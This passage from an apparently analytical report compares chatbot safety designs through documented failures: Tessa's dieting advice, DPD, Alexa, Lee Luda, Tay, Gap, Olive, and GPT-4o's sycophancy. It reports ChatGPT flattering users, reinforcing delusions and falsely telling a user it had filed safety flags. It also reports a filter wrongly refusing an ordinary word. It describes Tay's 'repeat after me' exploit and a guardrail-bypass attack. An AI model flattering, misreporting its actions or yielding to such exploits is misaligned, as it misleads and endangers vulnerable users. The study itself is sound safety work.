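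*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a safeguard in which clinicians decide the rules, a formal proof shows that the rules are consistent, and ordinary code applies them to each reply. The proof ensures, for example, that no rule requires a reply that another forbids, but it cannot show that the clinicians chose the right rules. The paper also cites research in which language models used as judges overrated chatbot replies and missed many safety problems that mental health professionals had identified. This is a reason for caution about any design in which one language model decides whether another's reply is safe.

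### Comparing designs directly

Some newer studies compare chatbots with each other, though not always on safety. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a feasibility trial from April 2026, compared a chatbot trained to deliver a short, goal-oriented therapy with an ordinary one based on GPT-4o. A third group only filled in questionnaires. Both chatbots generated their replies, so the trial tests the value of specialized training, not of rules. The participants were not seeking treatment, and the researchers focused on symptoms and well-being.

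Slingshot, which makes the therapy chatbot Ash, ran a safety test without real users, comparing its purpose-trained model with several versions of ChatGPT. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* reports that all of them handled direct questions about suicide well. On subtler prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drug use, ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful replies 42% of the time and Ash 6%. When the testers added attempts to get around the safety training, Ash's rate rose to 12%. If the figures hold up outside the company, specialized training can prevent a large share of harmful replies. Even so, 6% is far too high for a chatbot that talks to people at risk. The test also did not include a layered system built around the same model.

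The obvious next step would be a trial that randomly assigned people to a fine-tuned model with or without layers and had outside clinicians read the replies. If 1% of users received a seriously unsafe reply from one design and 0.5% from the other, researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The largest randomized trials among the 27 studies in *Barriers and Facilitators* had 865 participants in total.

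## Failure reports from services with scripted, retrieved and generated parts

Chatbots in public use hold far more conversations than any trial, so they run into rare failures that trials miss. A report of such a failure is most useful when someone has established which part of the system was at fault. In some well-known cases a language model generated the bad reply, while in others the program sent text written entirely by people to the wrong reader or without its context.

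### A generative feature added to a tested script

Tessa was a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and elsewhere built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, and software from X2AI (later renamed Cass). They adapted an existing online course into an introduction and eight scripted conversations on subjects such as exercise, advertising and critical comments about people's bodies. If a user asked something outside the script, Tessa replied that it had no answer yet and returned to the course (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*).

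The researchers then ran a randomized trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). It assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or to a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen slightly more in the Tessa group, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and that group's odds of staying free of an eating disorder were about twice as high. Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups. NEDA began offering Tessa on its website in February 2022.

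Later that year Cass upgraded its chatbots, including Tessa, with what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature". It used a generative component to write new answers.

In May 2023 news spread that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tested the chatbot by asking how it supported people with eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), its replies went from "healthy eating habits" to losing 1 to 2 pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried Tessa and got similar advice. Morris (2023) reports in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*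 that, according to Maxwell, NEDA called her claims a lie on social media, then deleted the post when she sent screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30.

In The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), Rauws describes two precautions Cass had taken. The feature drew only on authoritative sources, and its answers carried disclaimers, such as a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. Neither precaution addressed the danger that sound general advice could harm a particular user. An authoritative source may well recommend losing 1 to 2 pounds a week, which is generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health but can worsen the illness of someone with anorexia. A filter that compared the draft with its source would have passed this advice, because it was wrong only for the person reading it.

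### What the charity knew about Tessa

Rauws said the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said Cass never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both statements could be true if the contract allowed Cass to make upgrades without telling NEDA, but the press reports do not quote its terms.

Thompson's early comments fit her account. In Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023), she still describes Tessa as "a closed system" that gave set replies to set inputs. Rauws was less open at first. According to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), when a reporter asked whether Cass had added AI to Tessa, he replied that some of the company's chatbots had generative AI but did not say whether Tessa was one of them.

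In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder charity, had already complained that Tessa told her to choose fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". NEDA passed on her screenshots and the text soon disappeared. Rauws said the advice was part of the script and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team, denied that her team had written it. If both are right, somebody changed the script after the researchers had finished it, so the generative feature was not the only untested addition.

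Rauws described a second complaint from early 2023, this time about a generated answer, which he said NEDA had reported to Cass. Thompson did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, somebody at NEDA had seen a generated reply months before Maxwell did, though they may have thought it was scripted. Either way, the October complaint contradicts Thompson's statement that 5,200 people had used Tessa before the last weekend of May without any complaints to NEDA.

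The technical cause is also only partly public. After reading Maxwell's conversation, Fitzsimmons-Craft suspected a bug or "a feature turned on" that let the program improvise, according to WMAR 2 News' *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* (2023). Thompson confirmed that NEDA had found an underlying problem but did not say what it was. The generative feature almost certainly wrote the dieting advice, but no published record shows how Maxwell's messages reached that feature or whether any filter checked the replies.

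### Why the trial no longer applied

Fitzsimmons-Craft said that the original Tessa could not go off the rails "by design". Its construction did guarantee this for the wording in the program her team had built, but the guarantee ended when Cass changed the code. The new feature answered questions to which the chatbot had previously replied only that it had no answer. The upgrade therefore probably replaced a dull but harmless fallback with the one component that the trial had not tested.

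The users had changed too. The trial was for women at risk of an eating disorder who did not yet have one. Accounts differ on whom NEDA meant to serve afterwards. The Hospitalist reported a plan to offer Tessa to people who screened positive for an eating disorder as well as to those at high risk, but The Wall Street Journal wrote that NEDA did not offer Tessa to people it judged to have one. In May 2023, news coverage brought in people who wanted to test the chatbot, and many of them asked directly about weight loss, which women working through the trial's eight set conversations had much less reason to do.

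During the original study, seven of the researchers also checked the chatbot's messages by dividing up the transcripts and reading them every month. The transcripts included 52,129 user comments, and reading them took at most 60 hours over six months. Chan and colleagues recommended continuing such reviews even after a program is finished, because a change can introduce new faults. By May 2023 Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in Tessa's development. A simple program could have compared every outgoing message with the approved script and alerted NEDA to any that was not in it. It would have caught the first generated answer and probably the snack advice.

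Sharp, Torous and West (2023) conclude in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that results for a rule-based chatbot may not hold for one that uses AI, and that results for an AI chatbot may not hold after an upgrade. Results for a fine-tuned model may likewise not hold after its developer retrains it. Even for the original Tessa, the trial was weak evidence about unsafe replies because it measured users' concerns and symptoms rather than the quality of each message.

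Some later developers have kept to scripts. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* describes a rule-based chatbot that offers people a 30-minute session while they wait for eating disorder treatment.

### DPD's system update

The parcel delivery company DPD ran a UK customer service chat that combined human staff with what it called an "AI element". In January 2024 a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, who could not find out where his parcel was, got the chatbot to swear and write a poem about how useless DPD was. It also called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*. Beauchamp's post about the exchange had 800,000 views within a day, according to Government Technology.

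DPD said an error had occurred after a system update the day before and that it had immediately disabled the AI element. It did not say what the update had changed. TechInformed quotes the company as saying it had operated an AI element successfully "for a number of years". A chatbot that writes poems on request must have a generative component, but by January 2024 few companies had been using one in customer service for years, so the older AI element was probably something simpler, such as a classifier. The update may have introduced the language model, or it may have removed instructions or a filter that had kept an existing model on the subject of parcels.

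The remedy depends on which of these happened. If the language model was new, DPD needed to test it before launch. If a filter had stopped working, DPD needed to check after each update that the filter was still running. A list of banned words would have blocked the swearing, but blocking the poem would have required a judge model or a router that sent anything unrelated to deliveries to a fallback.

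Although Beauchamp still did not get his parcel, the separation into parts helped after the failure. DPD could turn off one component without closing the whole service, as Gregory (2024) describes in *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*.

### Text that people wrote for another purpose

A chatbot that repeats stored text cannot invent anything, which is an advantage if somebody has approved the text for the chatbot's users. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa failed in two cases where nobody had approved it.

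The first failure involved a socialbot, a conversational program built by a university team for the Alexa Prize. Reuters reported in December 2018 that the socialbot had told a customer "Kill your foster parents" the year before. An investigation found that it had quoted a post from the discussion site Reddit. Someone who hears a single sentence from a speaker cannot tell what it was responding to or whether it was a joke, as readers of the Reddit thread can. Public accounts do not explain why the program selected that sentence. Reuters also described a socialbot from Heriot-Watt University that read out the Wikipedia entry on masturbation, although the team had added controls to avoid risky subjects. The entry was presumably accurate, but that did not make it suitable for the listener.

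In the second case, in December 2021, a 10-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge. The speaker read out a passage from a web page about the "penny challenge", which involves touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug that is halfway into a wall socket. This can cause an electric shock or a fire. The page had described the stunt to warn parents about it. The passage closely matched the request because it explained how to do a challenge, but the program cut out the warning when it separated the passage from the rest of the page. The girl's mother was in the room and intervened. Amazon said that it had corrected the error but did not publish how its search had ranked the passage. The pharmacy example has the same weakness, since a correct passage about 500 mg tablets becomes dangerous without its heading.

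Retrieval can also expose the people who wrote the text, as it did with the Korean chatbot Lee Luda. The company Scatter Lab launched Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020, presenting it as a 20-year-old student, and about 750,000 people tried it within three weeks. Some received hostile remarks about lesbians, disabled people and other groups. Others noticed what looked like real names and addresses in the replies. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot in January 2021.

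South Korea's data protection regulator investigated and published its findings that April, so the design is better documented than most. Scatter Lab had trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion private messages collected from some 600,000 users of its other apps, one of which analyzed couples' conversations. The program selected each reply from a store of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. The regulator fined the company for using the messages without proper consent.

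Luda's users could therefore be sure that a person had written each reply, but that person had written it to a partner or friend and had not agreed to let strangers read it. Scatter Lab had tried to strip out personal details automatically. But with 100 million messages, a program that missed something in only one message in 100,000 would still leave personal details in a thousand, and there were too many messages to check by hand. For the version it launched in 2022, the company switched to a model that composes its replies. Such a model does not pick its replies from stored messages, although language models can also memorize and repeat parts of their training data.

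### Scripts that answer the wrong message

Even when people approve every sentence in a script, they can fail to foresee who will receive it. In December 2018 the BBC sent test messages to Woebot and Wysa, which both relied on prewritten replies at the time. One message said the writer was 12 and being forced to have sex. Woebot replied that it was sorry, but that this showed how much the user cared about connection, "and that's really kind of beautiful". Neither app told the apparent victim to seek emergency help.

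Both apps did respond to messages about self-harm by directing the user to help, so the developers had evidently planned for that emergency but not for abuse. Woebot's reply to the message about abuse might have comforted somebody upset about a friendship, and the program had probably assigned the message to a category of that sort. England's Children's Commissioner said that the apps were not fit for use by children. Woebot's maker introduced a minimum age of 18, and Wysa's maker promised an update. According to its developers, the classifier in Woebot's later trial looked for users who intended to harm themselves or others, so it might also have missed a message about abuse by somebody else.

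Tessa's original script had a similar problem. The researchers had filled it with praise to encourage users, and the program sent the praise whatever the user wrote. When it asked for a small goal for healthy eating, one user answered, "Don't eat." The scripted reply included the line "pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work". The team replaced this with a neutral line thanking the user for thinking about the question, which still did not challenge the goal of not eating.

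In a similar reply, Tessa praised a user who had written that she hated her appearance and had no friends. Sharp and colleagues cite this reply as evidence that the chatbot was not truly rule-based. Tessa did include an AI component, a statistical classifier that judged whether a message was positive or negative. Chan and colleagues call the chatbot a hybrid, but they attribute the reply to the prewritten text. They present the classifier as part of the solution because it let the program respond differently to a negative answer.

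The crisis module that came with X2AI's software made the opposite mistake. One user gave a good answer to a question about negative talk, writing that she would remind herself, "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations". The program reacted to the words about hurting herself and asked whether she had thought about taking her life. The exchange repeated itself for ten more lines, until she wrote that she had broken the bot and left for good. The researchers kept the module because it might detect a real emergency, but switched off less important triggers such as "change the subject".

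### Olive's birthday jokes

Olive, the assistant that the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths has used since 2018, is a well-documented recent case. iTnews' *Woolies primes Olive AI for call centre action* reports a Woolworths manager's 2019 explanation of its design. The program works out what the customer wants, matches it to a set workflow and fetches the data from the company's systems. Its voice channels used Google's Dialogflow. Genesys' *Conversational AI ingenuity*, a supplier's account of the telephone version, describes Olive handling thousands of calls a week, including refunds for missing groceries, which it completes without human staff.

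In February 2026 customers began to report odd remarks by Olive, Woolworths' AI assistant, on the telephone. After one caller gave a date of birth to reschedule a delivery, Olive said its mother had been born in the same year. A Reddit user who had posted about the mother said that Olive had mentioned an uncle in another exchange. "He was one of the 1st ever fuel cells," Olive said, according to Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*.

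Woolworths said that a staff member had written the birthday responses several years earlier to make Olive more personal, and that the company had now removed them. Many people had assumed that a language model made them up. Woolworths told the journalist Cam Wilson that Olive uses prewritten scripts for some responses. University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) suggests that anything resembling a birthdate triggered a matching "fun fact" from an old decision tree. The uncle's career as a fuel cell supports this explanation, since it reads like a joke written for a robot character.

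Some details remain unexplained. One person wrote on X that Olive had insisted to their mother that it was a real person and had described memories of its own mother's angry voice. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) repeats this claim, but the account is secondhand, and a joke about birthdays does not obviously explain it. Woolworths also did not explain why lines several years old caused a wave of complaints only in 2026. The University of Sydney article also mentions wrong prices for basic groceries, which must have had another cause, perhaps a weak connection to current price data.

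A scripted fault like this one is easy to repair. The same trigger produces the same line for every caller, so the company can find the line and delete it permanently. If the anecdote had been generated, Woolworths could only have made a recurrence less likely or added a filter to catch it. But because the wording was fixed, nobody needed to look at the line again once it was in the program, and a joke that may have seemed charming in 2018 alarmed people who had since heard a lot about AI systems that invent things.

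### A command that copied the user's words

A rule can also give users control over the wording. In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a teenager, on Twitter. Users discovered that Tay would post whatever they typed after "repeat after me", and they used this to make it publish racist and abusive messages. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability it had overlooked.

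Tay reportedly had cautious prewritten answers for some sensitive subjects. The command to repeat a user's sentence bypassed them, because it copied the sentence into a post without checking the content. It is still not publicly known whether Microsoft programmed this command deliberately or Tay learned to respond to it. Tay also wrote some offensive posts in ordinary replies, so neither the command nor learning from hostile users explains the whole failure.

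The copied posts would have been simple to prevent. Developers can leave out a command that repeats arbitrary text, or they can run the repeated text through the same output filter as any other draft. Filtering is less reliable, because an insult may not contain a banned word.

### Filters with the wrong settings

The clothing retailer Gap uses a chatbot powered by the startup Sierra. McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that it answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, topics that were supposed to be off limits. Chai dates this to December 2025 in *The Gap incident*.

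Sierra blamed a "bad actor" who had been trying to get around the controls on more than a dozen of its clients' chatbots. According to the company's statement in EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, its abuse detection stopped every attempt except those on Gap's chatbot, where someone had "inadvertently misconfigured" the guardrails. Chai, who works in marketing for another software company, objects that users got answers on other subjects simply by asking, without a sophisticated attack. The two accounts are compatible, because even a plain question can succeed when the filter is not working.

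If Sierra's account is accurate, the same person attacked many chatbots from one supplier, and the one with faulty filter settings failed. This would suggest that the filters, rather than the underlying models' training, kept the other chatbots on topic. That is plausible, since a general-purpose model has no reason to refuse a polite question about history unless it has been instructed to act as a clothes shop's assistant. But Sierra has an interest in presenting the fault as a single wrong setting. The statement does not specify the setting, how many messages the person sent to each client's chatbot, or how the chatbots otherwise differed.

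A filter can also fail by blocking too much. In January 2025 a customer of Virgin Money, a British bank, used the word "virgin" in a chat, and the chatbot warned him that it could not continue the conversation if he used such language (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'*; Latin Times, 2025). The bank said that it had already scheduled improvements to the chatbot, and a source told the Financial Times that it was one of the bank's older ones. The likely cause is a list of banned words that nobody had checked against the company's name, although Virgin Money did not confirm this. Testing the filter on a few hundred ordinary customer messages would have exposed the false refusal.

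### What failure reports leave out

Failure reports rarely give the number of conversations in which nothing went wrong. Beauchamp's exchange with DPD could have been one bad conversation in a hundred or one in a million. The reports on Tessa are a partial exception. Thompson said that users and the chatbot exchanged 25,000 messages over the last weekend of May 2023, and that Cass judged about 25 of them unhealthy. This is 0.1% of all messages, or 0.2% of the chatbot's replies if half the messages came from users.

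Even this figure may be unreliable, because Cass was judging its own product and the reports do not give its criteria. Traffic that weekend was 600% above normal, mostly because people had come to test the chatbot, so ordinary visitors may have received such advice less often. But ordinary visitors were more likely than testers to be ill and to follow the advice. A failure rate that seems low for a shop's chatbot can be unacceptable for one that talks to people with a deadly illness.

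The public also learns little about how most of these systems work, and usually has to rely on a company with a stake in the explanation.

| Service | Public information on the design | Who explained the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Detailed for the original script, very little for the added feature | Cass and NEDA, who disagree on several points |
| DPD | Almost none | DPD, in a brief statement |
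| Luda | Findings of a government regulator | The regulator and Scatter Lab |
| Olive | Descriptions from Woolworths and a supplier | Woolworths |
| Gap | Almost none | Sierra |

Without such information, people can easily blame the wrong part. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, lists Olive's remarks under the title *Woolworths' Olive Chatbot Reportedly Generated 'Angry Mother' Anecdotes During Support Calls* and places them after an upgrade to Google's Gemini model. The entry relies on a single article, Roche's (2026) *Woolworths "Angry Mother" AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses*, which discusses the dangers of generative AI but also states that customers would get the Gemini version only later in the year. iTnews' *Woolworths to incorporate agentic AI into its Olive chatbot* likewise describes the upgrade as a plan. A count of failures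 based on searching the database for generative AI would therefore include a joke that a person had written years earlier.

The reported cases are also not a random sample. Reporters are likely to cover a chatbot that swears, but a customer who gets a slightly wrong refund rule may never notice the error. Virgin Money's false refusal became news because the chatbot objected to a word in the bank's own name, while thousands of more ordinary false refusals would attract no attention. A company that reads its transcripts may fix a fault before any reporter hears of it. Layered systems are also common in customer service, so they would appear often in the news even if they failed less often than fine-tuned models. Comparing the two designs by counting news stories would require knowing how many conversations each handled and what users asked.

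## Failure reports from chatbots controlled mainly by training

ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, has no script. Training determines most of what it writes, although OpenAI also uses standing instructions and filters. Some of its worst failures came from training, and OpenAI has explained them in more detail than DPD or Sierra explained theirs.

### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

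On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

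OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which score replies on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

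An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user plans to put all their savings into one stock, and the model can write a candid reply or a flattering one. The main signal scores the candid reply 0.6 and the flattering one 0.4, while user ratings score them 0.3 and 0.7. Training on the main signal alone favors the candid reply. If the two signals count equally, the candid reply gets 0.45 and the flattering one 0.55, so training favors the flattering reply. This happens whenever user ratings make up more than a third of the total weight.

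OpenAI tested the update in several ways before the release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Generally good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
| Experts trying the model | Some thought its behavior "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |

The trial with users was a poor check for flattery because, like the new reward signal, it depended largely on whether users liked the replies. Flattery could therefore raise both scores. OpenAI released the update despite the experts' doubts and later called this "the wrong call".

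By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the standing instructions that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process.

The rollback did not end the wider problem. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The restored version may therefore have had a milder form of the same fault.

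### Why one change affected so many topics

A fine-tuned model uses the same weights to answer every message. In simplified form, each training step changes them like this:

new weights = old weights + η × (the direction that most increases average reward)

η is a small number that sets the step size. If users reward agreement in conversations about poems, business ideas and holidays, training can strengthen a general tendency to agree. That tendency also affects conversations about eating disorders, even if the training data contained none.

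A change to one script affects only that script. When Woolworths removed the birthday jokes from Olive, the chatbot's replies about deliveries stayed the same. The effects of changes to shared parts of a layered system can spread further, as they did with the faulty judge in the telephone triage test and with Tessa's upgrade, which affected many questions outside its script. But an engineer can read the code to find every step that uses a shared judge. Nobody can list all the messages that a change in weights will affect, so developers have to rely on tests, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

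The same spread can also be useful, because a model that learns to respond carefully to distress may do so even when a user describes it in words nobody anticipated. A scripted reply is sent only if the program detects that it applies.

### Safety training in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules. OpenAI did not publish a rate for such failures.

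One likely reason is that a language model adapts to the text in its context, including its own earlier replies. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) explains that this adaptation can gradually outweigh patterns learned in training. If the model has gone along with a user's delusion for fifty turns, those turns become examples for it to follow.

ChatGPT already had some layers at this point, including classifiers that blocked certain replies that went against the safety training. OpenAI admitted that some harmful content still got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. The hotline referral, however, was what OpenAI called "built into model behavior", so ChatGPT gave the number only if the model generated it. Woebot's program, by contrast, offered its list of helplines whenever its classifier was triggered.

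OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced another layer. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. OpenAI planned to use it to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected, because its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

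This router sends the user to a second generative model instead of a fixed text, so it can make unsafe replies rarer but cannot guarantee the wording. The benefit also depends on how many risky conversations the router detects. If it caught 80% of them and the second model failed half as often as the first, failures would fall by 40%, assuming the conversations it missed were as hard as the rest.

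### Reported effects of the new controls

By late October, OpenAI had begun rerouting sensitive conversations, retrained the default model, expanded access to hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of replies that met the company's standards in automated tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

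| Subject | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

These tests compared two versions of the model, so the gains probably came mostly from training. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a separate set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures.

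The effect of rerouting is harder to determine because OpenAI gives no separate figure for rerouted conversations. In real use, replies that fell short of the standards became an estimated 65% less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI attributes this drop to the improved model and the additional safeguards together.

Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, but their ratings agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Georgetown Law (2025) objects that OpenAI did not describe in detail how it identified problematic exchanges or commit to updating the figures regularly.

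In May 2026, OpenAI reported further training and a new feature called *safety summaries*. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. A request that looks harmless alone may look dangerous if the user talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) states that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. It gives no starting rate, so the rise could be from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors.

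Outside researchers have tried to measure what the app adds by comparing it with the *API*, which lets developers send messages to a model from their own programs. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of two models in each setting. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as it did in the app. It referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. GPT-5 differed much less between the two settings and was slightly worse in the app.

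This fits the idea that outer controls help a weaker model more, but the test was small and did not identify which part of the app caused the difference. The researchers also found that the same API endpoint reversed its behavior within two months, so results may not hold for long even when the model's name stays the same.

In a much larger evaluation from August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, concluded that models were not generally safer in consumer apps than through the API, except that the apps displayed banners with sources of help. The banners are scripted, like Therabot's emergency button.

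Recent tests still show weaknesses in the complete products. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the chatbot failed in five key areas when Common Sense Media tested it.

### The alarm that nobody connected

In May 2025, after the GPT-4o rollback, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation took about 300 hours over some three weeks, and that Brooks had no history of mental illness. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him stop believing this, and that he is suing OpenAI.

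Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He used classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025 to study emotional well-being. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's replies as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. They marked more than 90% as affirming that he was unique, according to Futurism.

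Adler ran the classifiers after the event, and his results show that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem. OpenAI had not committed to using them in ChatGPT, and there is no public evidence that they raised an alarm while Brooks was talking to it. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

To protect a user, a company has to run the classifier on live conversations, write code that responds to its results, and choose a response that helps. When Brooks realized what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT only claimed to have triggered such a response, telling him that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that people would review the conversation. Adler (2025) explains in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT had no way to start such a review, which OpenAI confirmed to him.

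Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm, but this human fallback also failed. The first personal reply told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and the next was a general message about errors in AI output.

Ordinary code could have handled the report more reliably. A button could have sent the transcript to a safety team and displayed a confirmation only after the system had recorded it. The model might still have generated false promises, but Brooks would have had a working way to report the conversation.

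Responding automatically to every flag would also cause problems, because dangerous conversations are so rare that most flags could be wrong. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a classifier caught 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Suggesting a break or switching to a more careful model after a false alarm does much less harm than ending the conversation.

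A program could also wait for several flags in the same conversation before interrupting it. ChatGPT's replies to Brooks would have exceeded almost any such threshold. But Adler's sample came from a conversation that had gone badly wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often the same rule would interrupt a harmless one.

### How much newer models have improved

Nicholls and colleagues tested whether newer models resist the influence of a long conversation. One of the researchers played Lee, a fictional user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and recorded 116 turns in which an earlier version of ChatGPT encouraged the belief. The team then gave five models the whole transcript, its first 50 turns or no history, and sent each model the same messages. They ran the models through the API, without the controls in the consumer apps, and had people rate the replies.

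GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies overall and tended to get worse as the conversation history grew. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were safer overall and intervened more strongly as it grew. When Lee asked for help with a letter telling his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 refused to present it as true. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* quotes the alternative it offered, a letter saying that Lee had been questioning reality and did not want to cope alone.

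This is good evidence that safety training does not have to weaken in long conversations. But it comes from one transcript with one fictional user, whose delusions were obvious by the end.

Transluce ran over 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model versions. Through the API, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, depending on the model, and almost never endorsed suicide.

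Many of the remaining failures involved practical tasks. A model might help write a farewell note or a story about suicide even though the details suggested the user was in danger. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that a single reply may now both encourage the user to seek support and supply the harmful material. A filter that only checked for a hotline number would pass such a reply. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research that found the opposite failure, in which chatbots were good at recognizing distress but often did not refer users to help.

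In 300 role-played conversations that clinicians designed for the company Mpathic, six major models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

Results from real transcripts are less encouraging than Lee's. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm and had newer models write the next reply. Every newer model showed less delusional and sycophantic behavior than the original chatbots, but so did GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. The conversations were selected because they had gone wrong, so a second attempt by the same model would tend to look better. This selection may also explain some of the newer models' apparent improvement.

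Newer and larger models were not consistently better in that test. GPT-5.4 also showed more delusional behavior when it received more of the conversation, the opposite of what Nicholls and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 Instant. The models and conversations differed, so both results may be right. Developers can't assume that a model that did well with Lee will do well in every long conversation.

### A billion users and several safeguards

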